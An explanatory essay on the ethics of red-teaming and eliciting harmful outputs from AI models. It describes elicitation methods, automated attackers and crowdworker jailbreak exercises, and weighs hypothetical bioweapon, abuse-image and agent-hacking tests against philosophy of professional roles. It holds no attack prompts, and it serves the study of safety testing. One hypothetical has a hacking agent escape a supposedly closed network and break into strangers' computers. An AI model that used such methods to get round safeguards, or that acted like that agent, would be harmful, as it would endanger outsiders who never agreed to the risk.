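# The ethics of eliciting harmful AI outputs for safety testing

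## What do people who elicit harmful AI outputs do?

Red-teaming an AI system means probing it as an adversary would, to find harmful outputs or behaviour. A harmful output is text, an image, computer code or an action that would wrong or endanger people if released or carried out, such as a page of racist abuse or a fraudster's script. Red-teamers try to get a chatbot or image generator to produce such outputs so that its developer can fix the weakness before other people exploit it.

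Capability elicitation is similar to red-teaming, but the tester tries to bring out the most a model can do in a dangerous field, such as biology or hacking, to measure the risk it poses. A refusal shows a red-teamer that a safeguard held, but it mostly gets in the way of measuring capability, because a model that declines to help may still have the knowledge, and a more skilled user may find a way to get it. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the usual methods: better prompts, tools such as a command line, several attempts with only the best one kept, and several copies of the model criticising one another's answers. According to the institute, research suggests that such methods can improve a model's performance about as much as training it with five to twenty times the computing power. An evaluator who asks only once can therefore badly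 underestimate what a model can do. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats elicitation as necessary for assessing certain hazards, but says that current tests cannot rule out a given capability and that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities may be too sensitive to share.

### From target to report

Testers first decide what harms to look for. Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the United Kingdom's online safety regulator, distinguishes open-ended exercises, in which testers look for anything harmful, from targeted ones aimed at a single harm, such as content that encourages eating disorders. The testers then write prompts, the requests that a user types into the system, and adjust them based on the responses. Some prompts imitate an ordinary user who comes across something harmful by accident, and others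 imitate a fraudster or a terrorist. Benchmark tests instead give every model the same fixed list of prompts.

Either a person or an automated classifier then judges the replies. A classifier is a program that sorts outputs into categories. Ofcom warns that both people and classifiers make mistakes. Testers often summarise the judgements as an attack success rate, the share of prompts that produced the harm being tested for.

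Developers also keep the prompts and replies because they need examples to work from when they build a fix. The resulting archive contains the very material that the safeguards exist to prevent. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed published exercises and found that some teams publish the full wording of the instructions behind a test, while others withhold it for fear of misuse.

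Finally, testers report their findings to whoever can act on them by retraining the model, adding a filter, or delaying or restricting the release. Experts told Ofcom that firms find this stage difficult and sometimes skip it because they are eager to deploy. This matters ethically because the usual justification for the test is that it leads to a fix.

### A borrowed military term

The US military coined "red team" for members of its own forces assigned to play the enemy in war games. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, trace the colour to the Soviet Union. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it to a Prussian war game of 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red for the enemy. The colour may well come from Prussia and the phrase from the US, where *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024)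 dates formal use to as early as the 1960s. The idea of assigning someone to be the opponent is older than both the colour and the phrase. Gillespie and colleagues mention the Catholic Church's devil's advocate, whose duty was to argue against candidates for sainthood.

Red teaming entered computer security in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency set up red teams to attack classified systems and find their weaknesses. In the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" to do similar work. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which proposed extending the practice to AI, described a security red team as a group that attacks its own organisation, "with some limitations to prevent lasting damage".

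The older practice of security red-teaming was fairly easy to defend because the organisation under attack had asked for it and rules kept the damage small. Gillespie and colleagues describe how AI red-teamers still look for ways into a system but now also provoke it into producing hateful, pornographic or biased material. Unlike a simulated break-in to a server whose owner agreed to it, a racist tirade that a tester gets from a chatbot is real, and the people it demeans did not agree to the test.

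### The crowdworkers of 2022

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early exercise at the AI company Anthropic. The researchers recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, who do small paid tasks online, and told them to "make the AI behave badly". The workers chose topics within their own tolerance for risk and held short conversations with a chatbot. At every turn the chatbot offered two replies and the worker picked the more harmful one. The workers made 38,961 attempts and, by their own ratings, succeeded in about 35% of them.

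The workers' choices of the worse reply were valuable because the researchers could use them to train a second model that scored replies for harmlessness. The training data came from 17,739 attempts against one version of the chatbot. The researchers used the scores in two ways. One group of chatbots drafted sixteen replies each time and kept only the two with the best scores. The researchers trained another group further, using the scores as a reward, a method known as reinforcement learning. The chatbots that filtered their drafts were the hardest to provoke at any size, though often because they were evasive. Those trained with the reward became harder to provoke as they grew larger. Both groups still produced some harmful replies.

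The abuse became training data for safer models, which is about as good a result as a red-teamer can hope for, but the process had problems. Some workers reused a fill-in-the-blank request for insults, which let them finish more tasks in an hour and earn more. Ganguli and colleagues counted the results as low-quality data. People also disagreed about what counted as a successful attack. When three reviewers rated a sample of 1,000 conversations, their agreement with one another and with the original worker was 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The researchers published the data knowing that someone could use it to train a more harmful model. They judged that the benefit to research outweighed the danger, but admitted that they had made the decision largely on their own, probably without hearing important perspectives.

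### Who does the work now

The researchers also worried that their crowdworkers, as laypeople, could not tell whether a chatbot's answer about explosives or drug synthesis was accurate. Developers have since brought in testers with the expertise to judge such answers. Ofcom reports that OpenAI invited 50 specialists to test GPT-4 before its release, each for between 10 and 40 hours. They were apparently paid about $100 an hour, compared with $15 to $20 for Anthropic's crowdworkers. Meta assembled 350 testers for Llama 2. Only about 20 were an internal team of employees, and the rest were outside experts and contract workers.

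Employees have the most secure position, but Gillespie and colleagues point out that employees may not be free to refuse a red-teaming request or raise concerns in public. Gillespie and colleagues also see companies shifting the work towards outside vendors, often overseas. IEEE Spectrum and *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Milton and colleagues, 2024) both note that developers commonly require contractors to sign non-disclosure agreements, which makes much of the work hard to observe from outside. Zhang and colleagues add that testers can find the harmful material they help create distressing.

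Governments also elicit harmful outputs. Britain's AI Security Institute has been building an evaluation team since November 2023, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, and it studies elicitation in fields that include cyber attacks and criminal misuse. Members of the public have been invited to take part as well, and at the DEF CON hacker convention in 2023 more than 2,000 volunteers, some of them children, attacked leading language models. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes later public exercises, including a pilot run with the US standards agency NIST in late 2024 and a Singaporean challenge across nine countries and languages. Other outsiders test models without being invited, as the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, did with six popular chatbots.

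An employee, a crowdworker paid by the task, a civil servant and a child at a hacker convention may all type the same request. If having a particular job can make a moral difference to that act, it matters which of them count as having it.

Software now writes many of the requests. Of the 228 published exercises and methods that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, 38 relied on people and 190 on automation. The split in practice may differ considerably, because academics have more reason to publish a new automated method than a company has to publish its routine manual testing. Still, the move towards automation is clear enough. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red because it judged that human exercises could not supply attacks in the volume and variety that training needs. Much like a human tester, GPT-Red sends a prompt, observes the reply and tries again. Before releasing its GPT-6 Astra model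 in September 2026, OpenAI combined internal and external testing with new rounds of automated red-teaming. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the best current practice as a mixture of manual and automated testing, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) says manual work is still critical for finding new kinds of weakness.

When attacks on AI models are automated, the people who write the attacking model's instructions still decide, to some extent, what harmful material is produced and how much. Feffer and colleagues rewrote five real sets of instructions, including Anthropic's from 2022, to cover three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. They gave each of the 45 versions to the same attacking model and launched 22,500 attacks on five target models. Very broad and very specific requests both drew out more harm than those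 in between. Instructions with examples were associated with higher success rates, and those with explicit definitions of harm with lower ones. Feffer and colleagues also reviewed existing instructions and found that those for people frequently include rules about what not to do, while those for automated attackers often assert that no ethical constraints apply.

### The question, and four cases

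Role morality is the view that a social or professional role can change what its holder may or must do. For instance, a defence lawyer may keep a client's confession secret, while a friend who heard the same words perhaps should not. On this view, testers might have a role-based permission, a moral permission that others lack because they don't hold the role. Most people would think badly of someone who spent an evening coaxing racist abuse out of a chatbot for fun, and less badly, or not at all, of a contractor who did it for a safety team. Perhaps the job itself makes no difference, and the contractor is justified by the purpose, the secure storage and the fix that follows, all of which a careful amateur could in principle supply. The claim that "it is my job" could also be a self-serving exemption, a supposed permission that really rests on the tester's pay or the employer's wish to release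 a product.

Four invented cases make the question more concrete. In the abuse test, a contractor gets a chatbot to write racist abuse. The text stays in a restricted log, so hardly anyone except the contractor will ever read it. It is not obvious whom the contractor has wronged, if anyone.

A biologist runs the biology test, which measures whether a model would help a novice develop a biological weapon. She needs to elicit the most capable answers the model can give, because a weak test could lead her to report that a dangerous model is safe. But thorough testing also makes her records more hazardous, because an answer that tells her nothing new could give an untrained person the information they lacked.

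In the image test, a tester checks whether an image model will produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM), a term that includes realistic synthetic images where the law covers them. If the model does, the test has created such an image, and in some countries the tester may have committed a crime.

The agent test involves an AI agent, a system that can take actions, such as running programs, as well as produce text. A capability researcher gives the agent hacking tools and runs it on a practice network to see how far it can get. The network turns out to be connected to the internet, so the agent can reach outsiders, the people and organisations that a test may affect and that have not agreed to it. If it breaks into their computers, the break-in is real. The researcher believed that the network was closed, and part of the case is how carefully she should have checked.

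## What could be wrong with producing a harmful output in a test?

A person needs special permission only for something that would otherwise be wrong, such as a surgeon cutting into a patient. If the contractor in the abuse test wrongs nobody by getting a chatbot to write a racist tirade, it doesn't matter whether the job excuses it.

A harmful output produced in a test might leak and help someone do harm, or it might wrong the people it depicts. The test might deceive people who have no part in it, and the work might make the tester a worse person. Some philosophers add that the model may have interests of its own that the test could harm.

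### If the output gets out

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and could cause harm or help someone cause it. The biologist's records are therefore hazardous from the moment she saves them, because they might spread. But if the model gives her a confident answer that would not work, the record is not an information hazard in Bostrom's sense, because the information is false. A racist tirade isn't one either, since it contains nothing that anyone needs to know to do harm. If it leaked, the damage would come from people reading it.

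Many of Bostrom's examples come from military research, and they fit the biology test well. A country that develops a weapon for its own defence also produces blueprints that spies may copy, and it may face its own invention in the next war. The biologist takes a similar risk when she tests whether the model could help an attacker, because the best evidence she can get is a page that would help one.

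Bostrom distinguishes several ways information can be dangerous. A data hazard is a detailed specification, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An attention hazard can arise even when all the information is already public, because someone points out which of many known possibilities is the most promising. Restricting access to the transcripts addresses the data hazard, but a tester who then announces that a model is strikingly helpful in one area of biology and useless elsewhere may have told an adversary where to look. Staying silent is also risky, because an adversary who notices a clumsy attempt to hide an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable.

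Producing a harmful output in a test may be wrong even if the records never leak and nobody is hurt. A driver who speeds through a village and hits no one has still wronged the people who live there by putting them at risk. Careful driving also puts them at some risk, and few would call it wrong, so a lot depends on how likely and how bad the accident would be. The biologist exposes strangers to a small chance of something terrible without asking them, and she owes them a justification that weighs the danger against the benefit. Bostrom leaves open how much say anyone but the researchers should have in such decisions. He sketches one response that would bring in less prejudiced outsiders, because scholars are likely to favour their own field, and a contrasting one that would leave inquiry free, because attempts to curtail it are dangerous too.

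### Intending the output

Testers can honestly say that they never wanted a leak, but not that they never wanted the output. The contractor wants the chatbot to write racist abuse, or at least wants to find out whether it will, and needs the text to show the developer what went wrong.

The doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence, depends on this difference. According to the doctrine, a person may sometimes cause a serious harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good, even where it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to the same good. In the usual example, one pilot bombs a military target, knowing that civilians nearby will die, while another kills the same number of civilians in order to break the enemy's will. Many people think that only the first pilot could be justified.

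The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives a traditional version with four conditions:

- The act must be good in itself, or at least neutral.
- The person must not want the bad effect, and must avoid it if the good is possible without it.
- The good must not come about by means of the bad effect.
- The good must be great enough to make up for the bad.

Plausible versions also require people to keep the harm as small as they can. Michael Walzer, writing about war, argued that they must accept some extra risk or burden themselves to do this.

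In the abuse test, typing a prompt is neutral and a safer chatbot is a good result, but the test may fail the condition in the doctrine of double effect that the good must not come about through the harm. In Anthropic's 2022 exercise, the researchers used the harmful replies to train safer models. If abusive text is a grave harm in itself, the contractor is using a harm as a means, which the traditional version of the doctrine forbids however useful the result.

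One reply is that an abusive paragraph in a restricted log is not a harm, because abuse hurts people by reaching them and this text reaches nobody. The contractor intends to produce the text but not to hurt anyone with it, just as a toxicologist who keeps poison in a cupboard doesn't intend anyone to drink it. A leak would be a side effect, since it would contribute nothing to the test. This argument seems right for most red-teaming of text.

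But someone usually has to read the outputs to judge them. Ganguli and colleagues had reviewers reread some of the conversations. Harm to those reviewers matters too, although an adult who knew what the work involved and could stop has much less to complain of than a stranger who is the target of the abuse. The researchers later published their data so that others could study it. That may have done good, but they could no longer defend the outputs on the grounds that nobody would see them.

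Some outputs also cause harm even if no one reads them, as when the agent in the agent test breaks into a stranger's computer. The researcher can still say she meant the agent to attack only the practice machines. But double effect helps her little, because it concerns foreseen harms, and she did not foresee this one. If she is at fault, it is for carelessness, and her defence depends on how well she checked the network. If she had pointed the agent at a stranger's system because the practice network was too easy, the break-in would have been her means, and the doctrine would count against her.

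The biology test raises what philosophers call the problem of closeness. Some harms are so close to what a person intends that it is hard to treat them as mere side effects. Even if the biologist only wants evidence about the model, she cannot quite honestly call the danger of the text incidental, because the text is evidence only to the extent that it is dangerous. She can truthfully say that she does not intend anyone to use it, which is a real difference, but it gives the public little protection if she stores the text poorly.

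Warren Quinn proposed a version of the doctrine that avoids some of this difficulty. It applies to cases where someone deliberately involves people in a plan to serve its purposes and harms them at least partly through that involvement. Quinn thinks such harm is sometimes permissible, but that justifying it takes a larger benefit than justifying harm to people who play no part in the plan. A tester who used a real child's likeness as an input would make that child part of the plan, whereas a leak from the biology test would endanger strangers who play no part in it.

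Another reason not to rely too heavily on the doctrine is that people are more willing to say someone brought about a result intentionally when they disapprove of the result, as Joshua Knobe's research found. A supporter of an AI test will probably describe a leak as an unfortunate side effect, while a critic of the same test may not. Some philosophers conclude that intentions are relevant to how well a person reasoned but not to whether the act was permissible. Those who disagree must still establish whether the output harms or wrongs anyone, which is what most of the argument in these cases is about.

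### The people in the picture

An article on the legal site Mondaq distinguishes sexual images made by using AI to alter photographs of an identifiable child from wholly synthetic ones, in which the child does not exist. UK law treats them alike, but the harms differ. An identifiable child can lose dignity and privacy, and suffers again each time the image circulates. The article quotes the lawyer Vicky Lankester as saying that when the child is wholly synthetic, "no harm can be caused to that 'child'".

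A sexual image of a real child plausibly wrongs the child even if only the tester sees it. Most people would feel wronged to learn that a stranger had made a sexual picture of them, even if the stranger had kept it in a locked drawer. A person can be wronged without ever feeling the effects, so the argument that an output harms nobody if it reaches nobody fails in this case.

Even if the tester in the image test doesn't want to depict anyone real, they may have no reliable way to tell whether the face on the screen belongs to a real person, because image models learn from existing pictures. A leak could also hurt real victims indirectly. The Mondaq article notes that realistic synthetic images can use up forensic resources and make it harder to identify children in genuine photographs of abuse.

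A tester who gets a model to write a racist tirade about nobody in particular does not insult the group it demeans, because the tester is neither addressing them nor endorsing the text. Similarly, a historian who shows a propaganda poster in a lecture on propaganda does not insult the people on the poster. But if the tester puts a colleague's name in the prompt, the result is abuse about her, and she could reasonably object to its existence. Testers can usually avoid this by inventing the people in their prompts.

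### Simulated abuse and simulated killing

It is hard to explain why making an image of a child still seems wrong if the child does not exist. *The gamer's dilemma* (Luck, 2009) raised a similar puzzle about computer games, which philosophers have argued about since. Hardly anyone objects when a player has one character murder another, and the usual defence is that nobody really dies. Yet most people find it repugnant when a player has a character molest a child character, even though nobody is really hurt in that case either. Unless the two acts differ in some relevant way, either both are permissible or neither is.

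Luck considered five possible differences between virtual murder and virtual child abuse. One was that only virtual murder is socially acceptable. Luck spent little time on this, and Danaher argued in *The Gamer's Dilemma* (2014) that he was right not to, since the fact that people accept something does not show that they should. The dilemma also assumes that most people share the two intuitions. Philosophers took this for granted for fifteen years, until Formosa, Montefiore and colleagues tested it with a survey in *An empirical investigation of the Gamer's Dilemma* (2024).

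*The Gamer's Dilemma*, the second part of Danaher's IEET essay, examines a more promising answer from Christopher Bartel. Bartel argued that virtual child abuse is itself an instance of child pornography, whereas virtual murder is not an instance of anything comparable. One can dispute this for a crude cartoon in a game, but it is much harder to dispute for a realistic image from an image model, because the picture is the entire output.

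Ali's *The video gamer's dilemmas* (2022) distinguishes virtual things that only represent the original from those that reproduce what is essential to it. Some virtual money is real money, because people can spend it, but a virtual murder is not a murder. By this standard, much of what testers elicit is real. A synthetic abuse image represents an act that never took place, but the image itself is real, and anyone who obtained it could use it as they would any other. Calling it a simulation is therefore a fair defence of the depicted act but not of the image. The same reasoning applies to an accurate answer in the biology test, which anyone who obtained it could also use.

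Other philosophers locate the difference in the player. Kjeldgaard-Christiansen, in *Splintering the gamer's dilemma* (2020), traces the intuition to what people assume about the player's motives. They assume that someone who kills in a game probably wants to win, but suspect that someone who chooses to act out child abuse may well want the abuse itself. If that explains the intuition, much of the revulsion should fade when people learn that the person prompting a model is a tester who hopes it will refuse.

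In one case from this debate, Bob works for a government board that gives games their age ratings, and he plays a game containing virtual child abuse only because it is his duty. He seems to do nothing wrong, which supports the point. But the example does not show whether his job or his protective purpose makes the difference, since he has both. It also does not quite match the image test, because Bob plays through scenes that a games company designed, while the tester may cause the model to produce a new and realistic image.

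Montefiore and Formosa, in *Resisting the Gamer's Dilemma* (2022), doubt that people's tolerance of virtual murder is a moral judgement. Games have let players shoot invaders and villains since the 1970s, and players may have become so used to justified killing that they stopped noticing when a killing was murder. Safety testers who elicit abusive outputs every day may likewise come to find them unremarkable, and their ease would then be poor evidence that nothing is wrong.

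Habits of shooting can't be the whole explanation, though. Few people mind that players can shut innocent characters in a room without doors for years of simulated time in *The Sims*, or rob them in *Skyrim*. A game that let players shout homophobic insults at gay characters would bother many more people. That example is uncomfortably close to the abuse test, and it suggests that part of what disturbs people is the expression of contempt for a group that suffers such contempt in real life.

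According to Ulbricht (2023), most writers on the dilemma hold that a virtual act is wrong because of something immoral it expresses, while consequentialists look to its effects. Both approaches make the abuse test fairly easy to defend. A contractor who elicits a slur to report it as a fault expresses no contempt, and keeping the output in a log limits its effects. The image test is harder to defend. The tester's motive may be just as good, but it does not change what the image is, whom it might resemble or what other people could do with it.

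### The tester's character

Even if the storage is secure and the output depicts nobody real, one might still think it bad for a person to spend the working day inventing cruelties. Virtue ethics, the branch of moral philosophy concerned with character, gives some support to this worry, since on many accounts people acquire virtues and vices through practice. Coghlan (2025) considers how solitary videogame play might threaten a player's moral identity. A red-teamer may have more to worry about than a player, because the red-teamer has to think up the malice rather than follow somebody else's script.

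On the other hand, novelists invent murderers without becoming murderous, and a red-teamer who studies how abuse works may become better at recognising it. Whether the work corrupts people is an empirical question. Even if it sometimes does, testers may not need anyone's permission to take the risk, any more than a removal man needs permission to risk his back. An employer may wrong testers by hiding the danger or leaving them no real chance to refuse, and testers may wrong others if they become callous outside work. Those would be serious complaints about how people run the work and how it affects testers, but they don't show that eliciting the output was itself wrong.

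### Deceiving people outside the test

Red-teaming often involves pretending to be someone else, such as a fraudster or a lonely teenager. If only a program receives the messages, no person is deceived. But on a live service, a tester posing as a suicidal teenager could set off an alert that a human moderator has to deal with. The moderator would mistakenly believe that a teenager was at risk, though only as a side effect, because the tester wanted to see the chatbot's reply.

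An agent test can involve people more directly. If a researcher tests whether an agent can trick someone into handing over a password, and the agent emails a real stranger, she is measuring the stranger's false belief. If the stranger is harmed, this is direct agency in Quinn's sense, and even if the stranger loses only ten minutes, the deception needs a justification. A company that commissions a test can warn its moderators and recruit volunteers to receive the emails. Uninvited testers have fewer ways to take these precautions, since warning the company may spoil the test.

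### Could a test wrong the model?

So far, this section has considered only wrongs to humans. A model could be wronged only if it had interests, meaning that things could go better or worse for it. *AI Welfare Risks*, a paper accepted by *Philosophical Studies*, argues that this is a realistic possibility for near-future systems under all the major theories of well-being. It also argues that reinforcement learning and restrictions on behaviour could harm such systems, which would create a partial conflict with safety work.

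Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims, in *Is there a tension between AI safety and AI welfare?* (2025), point out that safety measures can involve constraining, deceiving, monitoring and altering AI systems, all of which would raise ethical questions if done to people or animals. They find a moderately strong tension between safety and welfare, and recommend looking for measures that serve both. In red-teaming, for example, testers lie to the model, press it to do what it was trained to refuse, and give the results to developers who alter it.

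Developers have begun to look for evidence that models can feel. In May 2025, Anthropic's welfare assessment of Claude Opus 4 found that the model tended to avoid harmful tasks when it had a choice, and the company later let some models end persistently abusive conversations. In February 2026, Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 reported that the model put its own chance of being conscious at roughly 15 to 20%. These findings are weak evidence of feeling. Anthropic trained the models to refuse harmful requests, so they would probably avoid such tasks whether or not they had any experiences. A model also learns to talk about consciousness from human writing and its later training, which makes its estimate hard to interpret.

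It is quite uncertain whether hostile testing wrongs the model at all, and if it does, whether one conversation matters much. Scale could matter, since automated testers can run thousands of conversations in the time a person needs for one. This uncertainty gives testers some reason to stop once they have their result and not to bully a model for amusement. Only much better evidence that the model is wronged would justify dropping a test that protects people.

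### Sorting the four cases

The abuse test, as described, needs no special permission because the tirade is about nobody in particular, the contractor wants the fault fixed, and the log is secure. A careful amateur who stored the text equally well and reported it to the developer would do nothing wrong either. The answer would change if the text were about a real person or if the company published it.

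The biology test needs a justification because a leaked record could endanger strangers who never agreed to the risk. The biologist's good intentions do not remove that risk, so she may make the record only if she limits what she produces and guards it.

The image test needs permission for making the image as well as for storing it. If the image might show a real child, making it could wrong that child, and storing it securely would not undo that. Even if the tester could be sure that it showed no real person, the image might still circulate, and many people would still feel that such images should not exist. That feeling should not be ignored just because the debate over the gamer's dilemma has not produced an agreed explanation for it.

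In the agent test, the researcher needs only the owner's agreement to attack the practice machines. Breaking into an outsider's computer wrongs the outsider, and she cannot excuse it by saying that she meant to attack something else. Before she starts the agent, she needs to be able to justify any remaining risk that it will get out, and she cannot do that if she has not checked whether the network is closed.

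## Can a job permit what would otherwise be wrong?

A biologist who records hazardous information and a tester whose image model may depict a real child both owe the public a justification. Either might answer that they are doing their job. The historian Thomas Macaulay distrusted that kind of answer, and asked how a barrister wearing a wig could do for a guinea what, without the wig, he would think it wicked to do for an empire.

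Lawyers are still the main example in the philosophy of roles, because they regularly help one person at another's expense. *Philosophical Legal Ethics* (Luban and Wendel, 2017) dates the modern debate to the 1970s in the United States, when the civil rights movement and the Vietnam War had made many people suspicious of institutions. Critics attacked a "standard conception" of the lawyer's job, on which lawyers should pursue a client's lawful interests zealously, take no side on whether the client's aims are good, and be exempt from moral criticism for having helped.

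A tester might think similarly. She attacks the model as hard as her instructions allow, takes no view on whether the company should release it, and accepts no blame for what happens afterwards. Few testers would say this so bluntly, but several familiar defences of testing depend on some version of it.

### The case for special permissions

Rawls (1955), in *Two Concepts of Rules*, distinguished between justifying a practice and justifying an act within it. By a practice he meant an activity structured by rules, such as a trial or a game. Suppose a boy asks his father why J went to jail yesterday. The father answers that J robbed a bank and a court found him guilty. If the boy asks why people put one another in jail at all, the father says it is to keep the public safe. The judge considers what J did, while the legislator considers the law's future effects. Even if we have judges because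 they are useful, a judge may not jail someone just because it would be useful.

Rawls was defending utilitarianism, the theory that what matters is producing the most good overall, against the complaint that it would let officials frame an innocent man to deter crime. He asked readers to imagine an institution, which he called "telishment", that lets senior officials secretly arrange the conviction of an innocent person during a crime wave. Nobody would know whether a convict was guilty, and it is hard to see who would check the officials. The institution would almost certainly not be useful, even though a single framing might look useful.

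A testing programme can have the structure that Rawls described. Its designers weigh the danger of producing hazardous text against the benefit and write a protocol, and the testers follow it without reopening the question at every prompt. This is sensible up to a point, since people who decide prompt by prompt will be inconsistent, and their results will be hard to compare. But as with telishment, a rule that let a team secretly produce whatever it thought useful would be hard to defend, however useful each output seemed at the time.

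Rawls's argument also applies fully only to acts that a practice defines, such as stealing a base, which is impossible outside a game of baseball. A batter who asks for a fourth strike because it would be best on the whole has misunderstood what he is doing. Certifying that a model has passed an evaluation is more like stealing a base, but getting a chatbot to write a racist tirade is not, because anyone can do it without a protocol. So a tester who has to defend a tirade cannot simply point to the protocol, as the batter can point to the rules. Rawls warned against concluding that people act well whenever they follow the practices of their society.

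In his essay "Ruthlessness in Public Life", Thomas Nagel proposed an ethical division of labour, in which each official can attend to fewer considerations because somebody else attends to the rest. A tax inspector, for example, need not weigh every household's hardship if another office hears appeals. Nagel still thought there were limits on what officials could do to people.

Charles Fried offered a more personal defence in 1976. People may favour their friends over needier strangers, and Fried described the lawyer as a special-purpose friend who adopts the client's interests within the legal system. Luban and Wendel quote a harsh reply from two law professors, Edward Dauer and Arthur Leff, who said that lawyers treat people other than their clients as "nonpeople". Fried's argument is of little use to testers, because friendship may permit someone to spend Saturday helping a friend move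 house instead of helping a needier stranger, but not to endanger the stranger for the friend's sake. It is also not obvious that a contractor whom a company pays by the task is acting as anyone's friend.

Alan Goldman's 1980 book on professional ethics describes a more demanding idea, the strongly differentiated role, in which people must give the role's values more weight than ordinary morality would. Goldman thought that judges had such a role, because a legal system could hardly work if each judge replaced the law with a personal opinion, but he was sceptical about most other professions. Evaluators might have something similar when they report results. A biologist who finds that a model is dangerous should report it even if she expects the company to overreact, because nobody could rely on evaluations if evaluators adjusted them to get the response they thought was right. But this special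 duty of candour does not give her permission to create the dangerous text in the first place.

### Wasserstrom and Gewirth

Richard Wasserstrom, a philosopher and civil rights lawyer, worried in a 1975 paper that the lawyer's role made its holder "at best systematically amoral", because lawyers serve one person's interests when morality seems to require that everyone's count. He also recognised that people cannot do without partiality. Parents favour their own children, and a morality that condemned them for it would be strange. He did not claim to have worked out how to reconcile such partiality with counting everyone's interests.

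In 1986, Alan Gewirth rejected what he called the "separatist thesis", the view that professionals have rights and duties that may conflict with everyone else's morality. He argued that professions can have their own rules, but that those rules must be justified by principles that protect everyone's basic rights, and that a profession cannot justify infringing those rights by citing its own goals.

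This still allows a surgeon to do things that a passer-by may not. The surgeon has the patient's consent and knows how to operate, and anyone else with the same skill and consent could in principle claim the same permission. The biologist's job may matter in the same indirect way. It gives her a secure archive, colleagues who can check her judgement, and a developer who will read her report. An amateur usually has none of these, and so usually should not run the test. These facts justify the biologist in running it, and her job title would not justify her if her employer stored the records carelessly and ignored her reports.

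### Luban's four steps

David Luban's *Lawyers and Justice* (1988) is an attempt to give roles some moral weight without letting them settle everything. According to Luban, a person who breaks an ordinary moral rule in the course of a job needs to show four things:

1. The institution is morally good.
2. The institution needs the role.
3. The role needs a certain obligation.
4. The obligation requires this act.

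*Should a Good Lawyer Do the Right Thing?* (Wasserman, 1990) retells Luban's example of a charity's logistics officer who needs trucks from a local boss to get food to a starving village. She overhears him sending someone to commit a murder, and he tells her that she will get no trucks if the victim escapes. Luban lets her defend her silence by arguing that it gets her the trucks to deliver food that will save many innocent lives. An anthropologist in the same village might also need to keep quiet to continue her research, but Luban thinks that her research is not worth a life.

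In the biology test, the institution is the evaluation of dangerous AI capabilities. If developers delay or restrict models because of what evaluators find, the biologist resembles the logistics officer. If the company would release the model regardless of what she reports, she is closer to the anthropologist, who adds to knowledge at someone else's risk. Luban also thinks an institution can be worth keeping merely because nobody has a better alternative, and he sees the adversary system in ordinary civil cases this way. Such an institution cannot justify serious wrongs. AI evaluation at some companies may have no stronger justification than this.

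The second and third steps are easier. The work needs an expert who can judge the answers, and that expert has a duty to test thoroughly.

The weakest link is usually the fourth, between the obligation and the particular act. The biologist's duty to measure what a model can do does not require her to make every record she could. After ten alarming answers she may know enough to report, and an eleventh would only add danger. Even if she needs to see an answer, she may not need to keep it. She has to justify each kind of record separately, although a general argument for the value of evaluation is enough to justify the programme as a whole.

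Wasserman's deeper objection concerns the Lake Pleasant case, in which a murder defendant told his lawyers about two other teenagers he had killed. The lawyers photographed the bodies and told nobody, while the parents still hoped their children were alive. Luban uses the four steps to defend their silence, arguing that confidentiality supports criminal defence, which protects individuals from the state. Wasserman replies that Luban uses "required" in two senses. The logistics officer's silence is necessary to get the trucks, whereas the lawyers' silence is necessary only to obey the duty of silence, and one breach would hardly have weakened criminal defence. Because an institution's value rarely depends on a single act, it is hard to see how that value can justify a particular act.

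The biologist has a stronger justification than the lawyers. She needs the model's answers as evidence, just as the officer needs to stay silent to get the trucks. A given model may also get only a few serious tests, so one bad test could do more damage than one breach of confidence among thousands of criminal cases. But this justification holds only while new answers could change her report. After that, she is eliciting them because the protocol requires it, and Wasserman's objection applies.

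Ellmann (1990), in *Lawyering for Justice in a Flawed Democracy*, doubts that lawyers' ethics are as separate from ordinary ethics as Luban claims. American professional codes let lawyers turn down cases, raise moral objections with their clients and often withdraw, so lawyers cannot easily say that their role left them no choice. Testers who can refuse an assignment are in the same position. Those who would lose their jobs for refusing have a better excuse, but an excuse only reduces the blame for doing something wrong, and would not make the image test acceptable to the child in the picture.

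Luban's approach is least helpful in the image test for another reason. He approves of all-out advocacy mainly when a lawyer defends a weak party against a powerful one, such as a poor defendant against the state. Ellmann notes that Luban would restrain the defence even in rape trials, because the woman is vulnerable too. A tester usually works for a large company or a government, while a child whose face might appear in a model's output has almost no power.

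### The executioner of Paris

Charles-Henri Sanson became executioner of Paris under Louis XVI. After the Revolution he executed the king, and then members of one defeated faction after another, with the same professional detachment. In *Professional Detachment*, Applbaum (1995) constructs the best defence Sanson could have given, because it resembles what lawyers, officials and executives say about their own work.

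MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 26 Applbaum, "Professional Detachment"* presents Sanson's defence as an argument with the writer Louis-Sébastien Mercier. Mercier says that Sanson kills people for money. Sanson answers that soldiers and doctors take money too, and that anyone who approves of capital punishment cannot consistently condemn the man who carries it out. Mercier replies that the law may require executions but does not require anybody to become an executioner, and that Sanson will kill for any master.

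Sanson denies that he is a mere instrument. He says he serves public order, because without an official executioner the crowd would take revenge itself. He would resign if executions no longer helped to keep order, but he has to judge his role as a whole. If he executed only the people he personally thought deserved it, even those executions would become private killings.

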